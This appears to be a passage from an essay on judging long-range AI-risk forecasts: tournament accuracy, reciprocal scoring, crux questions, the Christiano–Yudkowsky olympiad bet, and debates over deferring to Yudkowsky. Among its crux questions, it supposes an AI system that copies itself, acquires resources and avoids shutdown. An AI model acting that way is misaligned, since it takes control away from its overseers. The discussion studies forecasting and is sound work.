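This rules out a strong link but not a moderate one. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to count as significant. Scores on 38 questions also contain a lot of luck, which hides part of any real link. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would then appear on average as

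0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

and the test would miss it about half the time. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, and the test would nearly always find it. The differences in skill were also small to begin with, because almost everyone in the tournament was good at forecasting.

The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on near questions and their estimates of a distant risk can miss skill that carries over. If the true risk were in the middle of the participants' estimates, skilled forecasters might cluster around it while unskilled ones scattered evenly on both sides. The correlation would then be zero even if skill carried over perfectly. Detecting this pattern would require comparing the spread of estimates among accurate forecasters with the spread among inaccurate ones.

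The short-range questions may also have been the wrong ones for this purpose. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-range forecasts hardly differed. If both sides give an event the same probability, its outcome cannot favour either side.

The institute measured how accuracy on near questions relates to opinions about 2100, and nobody knows which of those opinions are accurate. So far, neither the worried nor the unworried can say that the better forecasters are on their side, but the result does not show that short-range skill is useless at long range.

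### Why the skill might not carry over

Sempere argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that people learn to forecast by predicting, checking and adjusting, which they cannot do with questions that take decades to settle. They may also learn habits that work only at short range. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next six months but may be a bad one for the next fifty years. Forecasters often cannot tell where their intuitions came from, so they may not notice when to drop them. Sempere adds that they acquired these habits in a period of fairly slow technological change.

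The 38 results fit this account. Expecting little change worked well overall, since the rule "nothing changes" was at least as accurate as the individual forecasters. But on AI, where change was fast, the superforecasters did worse than the experts.

Long-range forecasts also depend on which good short-range forecasters one asks. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expects AI to change the world more than the tournament's superforecasters did. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, according to Astral Codex Ten, while the superforecasters put it at 9%. All these forecasters have good records, so a good record cannot explain why they disagree.

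Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on rare events. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of everything. F always states it. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for things that happen once in a million times. G exaggerates small risks enormously, but her record barely suffers, because few events have a true chance below 1% and she loses very little on each of them. If ε is the lowest probability that G will state, the number of forecasts needed to show that F is better is roughly

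1 ÷ ε⁴ for the log score, and 1 ÷ ε⁶ for the Brier score

which for ε = 0.01 is a hundred million and a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such a bias. If the true chance of extinction is far below 1%, a good record does not rule out that someone's estimate of it is a thousand times too high.

These enormous numbers depend on how the comparison is set up. F and G forecast different events, most of which are not rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, about 1,400 questions would be enough to give F a 95% chance of having the better log score. Large exaggerations would show up with even fewer questions. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, the odds would be about 20 to 1 in favour of a forecaster who had said one in a million for each.

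Karger's team is testing people on rare events whose frequency is known. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000. She changed her guess to one in 70,000. The actual chance is about one in 50,000.

A hint of this kind can have a much bigger effect on forecasts of extinction. Members of the public first gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. After they saw the probabilities of several rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million. But when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left, so their answers may show only that they thought the risk was very small. In 2024 Karger said that the team had not yet tried this with experts or superforecasters,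 so nobody knows how far the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% depend on the form of the question.

Deaths from bee stings are very unlike human extinction. Someone who learns to give accurate odds for accidental deaths has shown that she understands small probabilities, but not that she understands AI. Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle which extinction forecast was better either, because it would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03.

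### What can be said for using the record anyway

Some forecasting skill extends to questions decades away. In the 25-year study, specialists in nuclear proliferation were almost as good at identifying future nuclear powers 25 years ahead as five years ahead. But nuclear proliferation has known causes and past cases, and specialists were no better than anyone else on questions about borders. This supports trusting a record on distant questions that resemble the near ones, but offers little support for trusting it on extinction.

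Sempere also notes that other ways of judging distant claims, such as deferring to a well-known thinker, may be worse. For people who accept the risks, he suggests asking the same forecasters near and distant questions, waiting for the near ones to settle, and then giving more weight to the distant forecasts of those who did well. He calls this a "Faustian bargain" because short-range accuracy does not guarantee long-range accuracy. In the tournament, accuracy was almost unrelated to how worried forecasters were, so weighting the forecasts this way would leave the estimates for 2100 roughly where they were.

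Narayanan and Kapoor accept that records are useful for closer and more ordinary questions. They think someone who has predicted the timing of AI milestones well will probably predict the next ones well. They also say that if one had to trust either superforecasters or domain experts on extinction, it should be the superforecasters, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better. But the two groups did equally well on the tournament's settled questions, which weakens that reason.

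Better forecasts of the next few years could be worth having even if we learn nothing from them about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that modest improvements in forecasts of the next one to five years could save a huge number of lives.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Forecasts can be scored without waiting for the outcome through *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends splitting people with strong records into two separate groups and paying each person more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and have no particular bias, her best guess at their median is also her best guess at the truth.

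The researchers tested the method on questions that could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID cases and oil prices, about three weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third received prizes by lottery, so its members had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, with standardised errors of −0.53 and −0.52 (lower is better), while the third scored −0.34. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

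The method rewards a forecaster for copying the others' optimism even when she thinks it is excessive, and for ignoring important information that only she has. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on different teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers need to keep the teams anonymous.

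The tournament used reciprocal scoring for all questions about years after 2030, and the people with the best scores were less worried. Among the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though only five experts were in that top fifth. Hadshar gives a reason to doubt that this supports the lower estimates. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts, and the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other.

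Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth, and they doubt that it does for extinction from AI, where there is so little evidence to find. Now that the tournament's medians are public, future forecasters could also score well by staying close to them, and their estimates would then converge without anyone having learned anything. The experiment that supports the method looked only three weeks ahead, so it doesn't show that the method works for distant questions.

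### Questions that connect the near to the distant

Another approach is to ask people how a near event would change their view of a distant one. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

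Each person's answers have to fit together:

estimate now = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no

For example, someone who gives a claim a 25% chance of being true might give an event a 20% chance, and say that her estimate for the claim would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. These estimates are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Someone who says that her estimate would rise either way has made a mistake and should raise it now.

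One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would become less worried if years passed without one. On average, the participants expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The debate itself also narrowed the gap only slightly, with the worried group's median going from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Half of the worried people who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk was getting after the release of GPT-4.

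Conditional questions are easy to misread as causal ones. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of asking how many people will die of COVID if the government requires masks, and how many if it does not. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still give a higher number for the first question, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Such forecasts are still useful for predicting deaths once we know whether there is a mask rule. For deciding whether to impose one, Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the government did so immediately and everything else stayed the same.

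### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of tournament questions settles in 2030. They cover global temperature, the cost of hydrogen, the use of nuclear weapons and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this last event a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If it happens, the odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of 9, and if it does not, they will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

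Once the 2030 results are in, the institute can check whether the people who were accurate up to 2025 were also accurate over eight years. This is a better test of whether skill carries over than comparing accuracy with opinions, because both sets of forecasts will have known outcomes. Those results will still come seventy years before 2100.

Results about the speed of AI progress may matter more than general accuracy scores. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A large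 part of their disagreement is therefore about timing, and the answers in 2030 will be some evidence about that, whichever group forecasts better.

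## Testing worldviews against each other

Some people believe the world usually changes slowly, while others believe it will change very fast once machines can outthink people. Nobody can check either belief directly, but each leads to forecasts on many smaller questions. A fair test of two worldviews requires finding questions on which they give different probabilities, recording those probabilities, and applying the odds rule when the answers are known.

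### Setting up the test

Each side writes down probabilities for a list of events over the next few years without seeing the other's. The two sides keep the questions on which they differ most and agree on how and when to settle each one. They also list the conditions that would invalidate a forecast, such as a war, before either side knows whether it will need the excuse. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can calculate the likelihood ratio.

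Some disagreements are much more useful than others. The last column of this table shows the average number of independent questions needed for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favour of side B if B's probabilities are correct.

| Side A's probability | Side B's probability | Odds move towards B if it happens | Odds move towards A if it does not | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 149 |
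| 8% | 16% | 2 | 1.1 | 87 |
| 33% | 67% | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 9 | 2 |

If an event happens, it shifts the odds between two worldviews by a factor of 2 whether they gave it 8% and 16% or 33% and 67%. But an event with a 16% chance usually doesn't happen, and then the odds hardly change.

### The olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued at length about how suddenly AI would become powerful. The argument led each of them to give a probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records both numbers. Christiano settled on 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on it, said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

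Christiano also wrote down how he would react. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", which is a factor of 2 (16 ÷ 8). If no AI did, Christiano would get an eighth of a bit, a factor of about 1.1 (92 ÷ 84). If an AI won gold, he would also raise the probability he gave to world-changing AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and to a sudden jump to very powerful AI from 30% to 50%. Both changes roughly double the odds.

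Systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true. The question was fairly careful, but the two forecasters had described different deadlines. Yudkowsky had first referred to AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that year's olympiad. Christiano asked for his stricter wording to apply in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The difference would have mattered if the first success had come in October.

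Christiano had said in advance that the result would reveal little about the deeper disagreement. His 8% was a hunch about a field he had never worked in. Automated theorem proving had no clear trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so the question did not test his belief that progress is smooth in crowded, well-funded fields. A commenter called doubling Yudkowsky's weight far too much and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that other people need not change that weight by a factor of 2, since the bet compared a few hours' thought by each man and people had other evidence about both.

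The medal is even weaker evidence about the two men's worldviews. If it was 12% likely on Yudkowsky's general picture of AI and 10% likely on Christiano's, it changes the odds between those pictures by a factor of only 1.2.

One commenter under Christiano's post gave the same event 30%, based only on an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. The medal favours this commenter over Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.9, almost as much as it favours Yudkowsky over Christiano. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, so Yudkowsky did better than most people who had thought about the question. This counts in his favour, but it is only one event.

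### When both sides expect the same near future

Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the olympiad because they could not find anything better. They looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could also make a surprising forecast, but found no clear disagreement that would be resolved before what Christiano called "the end of days". Yudkowsky had suggested three events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, companies spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano did not expect programmers to earn that much, and expected the $10 trillion only after people had faced the main danger from AI. He was willing to bet on growth, but if Yudkowsky won, the bet would probably pay out only when the end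 of the world was close. Christiano also said he didn't think "worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

The 11 worried people and 11 sceptics in the eight-week debate on AI risk met the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes their search for good questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The project produced about 250 ideas. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 and spent about an hour each on the four most promising.

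No single question accounted for more than about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. This is partly because someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% cannot expect more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise it to 1%, or her estimate should already be higher. The answers for 2030 also leave seventy years in which a catastrophe might or might not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react if several of the events happened together, so the questions might resolve more of the disagreement as a group than they do individually.

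The two sides might also agree on a question's wording but interpret the answer differently. If a question about an AI resisting shutdown resolved as "yes", a worried participant might picture an AI defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless incident that technically met the definition. It helps to ask each side beforehand for examples of what would count as a "yes".

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, though three of the six were reacting to events outside the debate. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Their median rose slightly but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the group did not clearly move towards the worried participants' view. The published version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), which covers two such studies, concludes that neither group changed its long-term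 estimates.

The two groups seem to have understood each other. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched what the other side had written about itself. But they started from different reference classes. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants began from cases where a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans reached most continents and many large mammals died out. No event before 2030 was likely to show which reference class was right.

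The worried participants were also more willing to trust long theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations. This difference could be tested on other subjects. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests studying whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately. If they do much worse on questions that resolve soon, that would be some reason to doubt their forecasts for 2100, although the theoretical arguments about AI might be better than most.

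In an *adversarial collaboration*, rival researchers design a test together. These projects work better when experiments can give a quick answer. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a psychology project on whether members of minority groups stand out more to observers, after which the two camps' confidence converged. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Clark and Tetlock asked 29 scholars from 13 projects whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. All of them had finished their projects, so the figures leave out rivals who gave up.

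### Views that never seem to miss

Testing two worldviews against each other requires numerical forecasts from both sides on the same question. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the olympiad's hardest problem, but Yudkowsky never gave a figure for it, so no result could have favoured one man's view over the other's. If one side says only that the future is hard to predict, critics can ask its supporters for numerical ranges. Those ranges should be wider than the rival's, so results far outside the rival's range are evidence for the less certain view. Christiano accepted this, saying that an AI winning a gold medal would be general evidence that his own ranges were too narrow.

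Even a clear forecast can escape a test through an auxiliary assumption, an extra belief that a view needs before it implies anything about a particular event. Suppose an economist thinks an economy is fragile. If the official figures on household debt are accurate, her view implies a 90% chance of a recession within three years. If they are wrong, it implies 40%. She gives the figures an even chance of being accurate. A rival gives a recession 40% in any case. No recession comes. Her view had given that outcome

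0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%

and the rival had given it 60%, so the odds move towards the rival by only 1.7. If she had vouched for the figures beforehand, they would have moved by 6.

Most of the blame for the miss falls on the figures, and her probability that they are accurate drops from 50% to 14%. This is a reasonable response, but it means that the next time she uses the same figures, she should give a recession only about 47%, close to her rival's 40%. Blaming the figures therefore brings the two views' forecasts closer together. If she blames them and then forecasts 90% again, she is being inconsistent.

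The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought all scientists protect their main ideas in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he described a research programme as a "hard core" of beliefs that its supporters keep, surrounded by a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when a result goes wrong. An adjustment is respectable if it leads to new predictions, some of which come true. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, to explain why energy seemed to go missing in some radioactive decays. The proposal looked like a desperate rescue, but others could test it, and physicists detected the particle in 1956.

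Researchers who test rival theories of consciousness have met this problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), a report from one such project, explains that some theories needed extra assumptions to predict anything about a given experiment, so their supporters had little confidence in those predictions. Looking for experiments on which every theory made a prediction could also lead researchers to test side issues, a weakness the olympiad forecasts shared.

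### Forecasts made before and stories made after

People can usually explain an event once it has happened. A worldview's supporters might say their view made the event 90% likely, but they might have said the same of the opposite outcome. The two probabilities would add up to 180%, so at least one must be wrong, and their explanation alone doesn't show which. The odds rule requires the probability assigned under the view before the event, so it matters that someone wrote it down.

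Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether successful prediction supports a theory more than *accommodation*, which means building the theory to fit facts already known. William Whewell held that a theory which predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought the advantage of prediction was imaginary. He argued that a person who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and that those grounds, rather than the prediction, support the theory.

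The philosopher Patrick Maher gave an example in which the timing of a prediction clearly matters. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before any toss, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now put forward the same sequence, but the second person's forecast of the last toss is far more believable. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 634 billion billion billion, so she almost certainly has some method of telling how the coin will land, while the first person has given no evidence of one.

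In other cases, fitting a theory to the facts is sound. Colin Howson, another philosopher, imagines drawing many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and using the share of black tickets drawn to estimate the share in the urn. The estimate comes entirely from the data, and the data support it well.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the danger in accommodation, or building a theory to fit data already known, is *overfitting*. An overfitted theory is so flexible that it matches the noise in the data as well as the pattern. In their view, accommodation is a bad method only if it does nothing to prevent this.

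The spread of nuclear weapons shows how a model that fits the past more closely can predict the future less well. The first four countries to test them did so in 1945, 1949, 1952 and 1960. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, can pass exactly through all four points. A straight line has only two and misses most of them slightly. Extended to 1964, the curve gives about two nuclear powers, fewer than the four that already existed, while the line gives five, which was correct. The line was wrong over a longer period, since it gives 13 nuclear powers for 2006, when eight countries had tested a weapon.

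A worldview that its supporters have patched after every surprise is like an overfitted curve: it fits the past perfectly but may be useless for predicting the next year. A successful forecast is evidence that they have not done this, but the evidence is indirect, because an overfitted theory can be right by luck. Someone who carefully builds a simple theory from twenty cases may also do better than someone who built one from ten cases and predicted the other ten, because she had more cases to learn from.

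Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that fitting a theory to existing data has an advantage over prediction, because people who have already announced a theory have a motive to doctor the data they then collect. He thinks this should reassure people who are sceptical of climate models that scientists have adjusted to match past records. Forecasters have a similar motive, since they want the outcome to count as a success once they have made a public prediction. A forecast is therefore most useful as evidence when someone else judges whether it came true.

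Predictions also lose their advantage if people lie about the order of events. *State of the field*, a review of the debate by Douglas and Magnus (2013), considers a scientist who announces as a prediction a result she has already obtained. We would call that cheating, which makes sense only if predictions normally deserve more credit. A commentator who rewrites an old forecast after the event does much the same thing, so it is important to have the dated original.

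### Scoring whole schools of thought

Tetlock's proposal that rivals agree on likelihood ratios in advance grew out of a dispute between two schools. He and his colleagues call them Radical Skeptics, who think long-range political forecasting is hopeless, and Moderate Meliorists, who think it works on some topics. The 25-year study found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Meliorists can say they expected this mixed result, and Skeptics can say that half the evidence supports them. The Meliorists' view is hard to refute unless they name the topics beforehand.

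Forecasting the size of an effect is more informative than forecasting whether there is one. Suppose the two schools forecast how much better specialists will do than generalists in the next long-range study. Skeptics give 80% to no advantage, 15% to a small one and 5% to a large one. Meliorists give 30%, 40% and 30%. If specialists show no advantage, the odds shift towards the Skeptics by a factor of 2.7. A small advantage shifts them towards the Meliorists by a factor of 2.7, and a large one by a factor of 6. With a yes-or-no forecast, either advantage would shift the odds towards the Meliorists by a factor of 3.5.

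These bets are "reputational" because the loser loses some credibility. Tetlock and colleagues call the independent reviewers' marks "Lakatosian scorecards" because an excuse earns credit only if, like Pauli's proposal of the neutrino, it leads to a new prediction that could prove false.

Tetlock is more cautious about what a school's record means. In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), he considers theories of international relations such as neorealism, which holds that states compete for security because no higher authority keeps order, and neo-institutionalism, which holds that international institutions can help states cooperate. These theories describe what happens when other things are equal, which they never are in world politics. Tetlock therefore concludes that a theorist's forecasting skill is weak evidence about whether the theory is true.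 He thinks it is much better evidence of how far to trust the theorist's claims about what would happen if a government chose one policy over another in a particular conflict.

This argument is persuasive for individual theorists. Two neorealists can agree that threatened states seek stronger weapons and still disagree about whether a given country will build a bomb, because one knows more about its scientists and budget. The argument is weaker for a whole school over a long period. If nearly all neorealists made the same mistake on many unrelated questions, and their rivals did not, the theory would be the most likely cause. An auditor could test for this by comparing how much forecasts vary within each school with how much they vary between schools. If members of one school disagree with each other as much as they disagree with outsiders, the scores reflect individual judgment and provide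 little evidence about either theory.

### A wager on an ordinary economy

In February 2026 deBoer publicly offered to bet Alexander that the American economy would look much the same in three years. One of his conditions was that no occupational category used by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics would have lost half its jobs by 14 February 2029.

Commenters saw this condition as the likeliest one to fail, for reasons that might have nothing to do with AI. Some categories are very narrow, and there are many of them. Suppose there are 800, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of halving within three years for unrelated reasons. If they are independent, the chance that at least one halves is

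1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

so deBoer could easily lose without being wrong about AI. One commenter suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs. Another asked how often a category had halved in three years before, which is the base rate that both men would need before agreeing to the condition.

The other conditions have the opposite problem, because they would probably hold whichever man is right. New technology usually takes years to spread through an economy, so even someone who expects human-level AI around 2030 might give an ordinary economy in early 2029 an 85% chance. If deBoer gives it 97%, three ordinary years would shift the odds in his favor by a factor of only 1.1, while a transformed economy would shift them against him by a factor of 5.

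One commenter described a similar bet with the group behind *AI 2027*, in which the sceptic bet that the American economy would not average more than 20% annual growth over any five years before the bet ended. At that rate, the economy would become about two and a half times as large in five years. The sceptic would still win even if AI put millions of people out of work and doubled the country's growth rate.

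The commenters' examples suggest better questions. They expected AI to replace call-centre workers and people who write routine advertising copy well before it changed the whole economy. If one side expected call-centre jobs to fall by 40% by 2029 and the other by 10%, each could give a probability for a fall of more than 25%. Those probabilities might differ enough for the result to shift the odds between the two views substantially in either direction, although it would mostly be evidence about how quickly companies adopt AI.

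## The dispute over how much weight a record deserves

People with rival worldviews seldom make forecasts that would show which view is right, so anyone deciding whom to believe usually has to rely on whatever record a forecaster has. They may then defer, which means moving their own probability towards someone else's because of who holds it. In 2022, people who study AI risk argued about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, who had recently written that AI would almost certainly kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". He had probably thought about the danger for longer than anyone else, and he and Bostrom had done the most to develop the case for taking it seriously. A newcomer who could not judge the arguments therefore had an obvious reason to adopt a probability close to his.

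### Garfinkel's list of errors

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that newcomers should be cautious about deferring to Yudkowsky on AI risk. He listed claims from Yudkowsky's career that he considered too dramatic and too confident.

| Date | What Yudkowsky believed, on Garfinkel's account | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
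| 1999 | Nanotechnology, the building of devices atom by atom, would arrive suddenly by 2010 and would probably wipe out humanity | Wrong |
| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would find some key insights and build an AI that soon took over | Unsettled, but progress since then has needed enormous computing power |
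| Early 2010s | AI had roughly a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe | Unsettled; Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had too many gaps to support the figure |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about rational choice gave strong grounds for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous | Disputed |

Garfinkel calls only the first two errors fairly clear-cut. He admits that it may be unfair to bring up the nanotechnology forecast, which Yudkowsky made when he was about 20. He includes it because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's later forecast about AI, which also predicts near-certain doom from a new technology in the near future. Yudkowsky also acted on the nanotechnology forecast. His institute originally set out to build a superintelligent AI quickly, because he thought nothing else could prevent a war fought with nanotechnology.

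The 2008 claim comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a "brain in a box in a basement" that would learn to rewrite its own code. His reasons included that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte and that a small difference in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Hanson thought computing power and data mattered more, and AI has developed more as he expected. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to build AI from hand-written facts that now looks like a dead end.

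Garfinkel's last complaint is that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken these errors into account. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had often disowned everything he wrote before 2002. Garfinkel reads those statements as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about AI, not why he got the dates wrong. Disowning an old forecast does not remove it from a person's record, but it can be a reason to expect better forecasts if the person has changed whatever produced the mistake.

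Garfinkel recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but he thinks people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on AI risk. He estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at a low to middling single-digit percentage, which he describes as still extremely high.

### What a hand-picked list can show

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a complete survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. Garfinkel accepted that hand-picking is normally bad practice, but thought it fair for someone whom people already admire and who often points to his own successes. Garfinkel later explained that he had formed his opinion while reading old papers and mailing lists, and had then written down the first examples that came to mind. He conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim, and that he could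 have presented the post simply as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

How much the list proves depends on how often a critic could find similar errors in other people's pasts. Suppose a determined critic could find two errors this bad for 95% of people who are prone to dramatic overconfidence. One commenter claimed to be able to write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. If that is true, the critic would also succeed with about 95% of everyone else, and the list wouldn't shift the odds of overconfidence at all. Garfinkel disagrees, because he thinks it is very unusual for someone of about 20 to decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. If a critic could find similar errors for only 20% of other people, the list would raise the odds of overconfidence by a factor of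 nearly 5.

Nobody has made the comparison, but it would not be hard. The same critic could spend the same number of hours on the early writings of five other well-known people in the field.

The 2001 forecast is also ambiguous. Yudkowsky had called it only a guess that depended on funding, and the same commenter thought that his range of 2005 to 2020 sounded more like a 70% range than a 90% one. When 2020 ended without such an AI, the odds shifted from Yudkowsky's view toward the view of someone who was sure it would take longer, by a factor of about 3.3 if he meant 70% and 10 if he meant 90%.

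### Ngo's replies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight and that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. But in the comments under Garfinkel's post, he objected strongly to Garfinkel's method.

Ngo mainly argues that people who open up a new subject have to make bold claims before there is much evidence, so some of the claims will be wrong. Most other people in the field had no comparable list of errors because they had made no comparably bold claims. If we mark people down for visible errors and ignore those who never said anything that could be wrong, we will end up trusting the quietest people. Ngo thinks this does a lot of harm because a few people produce most of the important ideas. He adds that these ideas look obvious in hindsight, and we forget how many foolish things we would have said while trying to invent them.

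He also argues that some people publish the probability their own analysis implies, while others first adjust it to allow for everyone who disagrees with them. Those who adjust will usually look better calibrated, even if they have done no thinking of their own.

Suppose three analysts study a question separately and arrive at 90%, 20% and 10%, which average 40%. Out of modesty, each then moves halfway towards 20%, which they all believe to be the usual opinion. They publish 55%, 20% and 15%, and the average falls to 30%. Anyone who defers to the published figures is partly deferring to the analysts' beliefs about what other people think. If the event does not happen, the first analyst's Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.30, although she knows no more about the subject. Ngo fears that this leads to a cycle in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring. Huang's simulated scientists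 lost accuracy in a similar way when they copied one another too early.

Ngo's point about modesty is a good reason not to rank people by comparing the two kinds of number, but it also counts against adopting Yudkowsky's figure. If the figure reflected only his own analysis, a reader who wants to act on it still has to allow for everyone who disagrees. Forecasters could avoid much of the confusion by publishing both numbers.

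Ngo's other evidence is weaker. He notes that the effective altruism movement had come much closer to Yudkowsky's view over the previous decade, and he considers this more compelling than anything on Garfinkel's list. But many of its members learned the arguments from Yudkowsky or from people he had influenced. Their agreement is still some evidence for his view, since they could have rejected the arguments, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement from people who had reached the view independently.

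### Originality and reliable probabilities

Garfinkel readily granted that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, but replied that whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight is a separate question. He wrote that the first person to take seriously the idea that COVID escaped from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did.

A pioneer may even be a worse judge than the people who come later. Garfinkel mentions that pioneers may be attached to their theories, and that people can be early because they are too confident. Suppose twenty people who reason equally well consider a new and incomplete argument that deserves a probability of 20%, and their estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 39% on average. If the person who holds it is the first to speak up, the pioneer's estimate will typically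 be almost double what it should be. Garfinkel still thinks that people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, because pioneers have had the most time to think.

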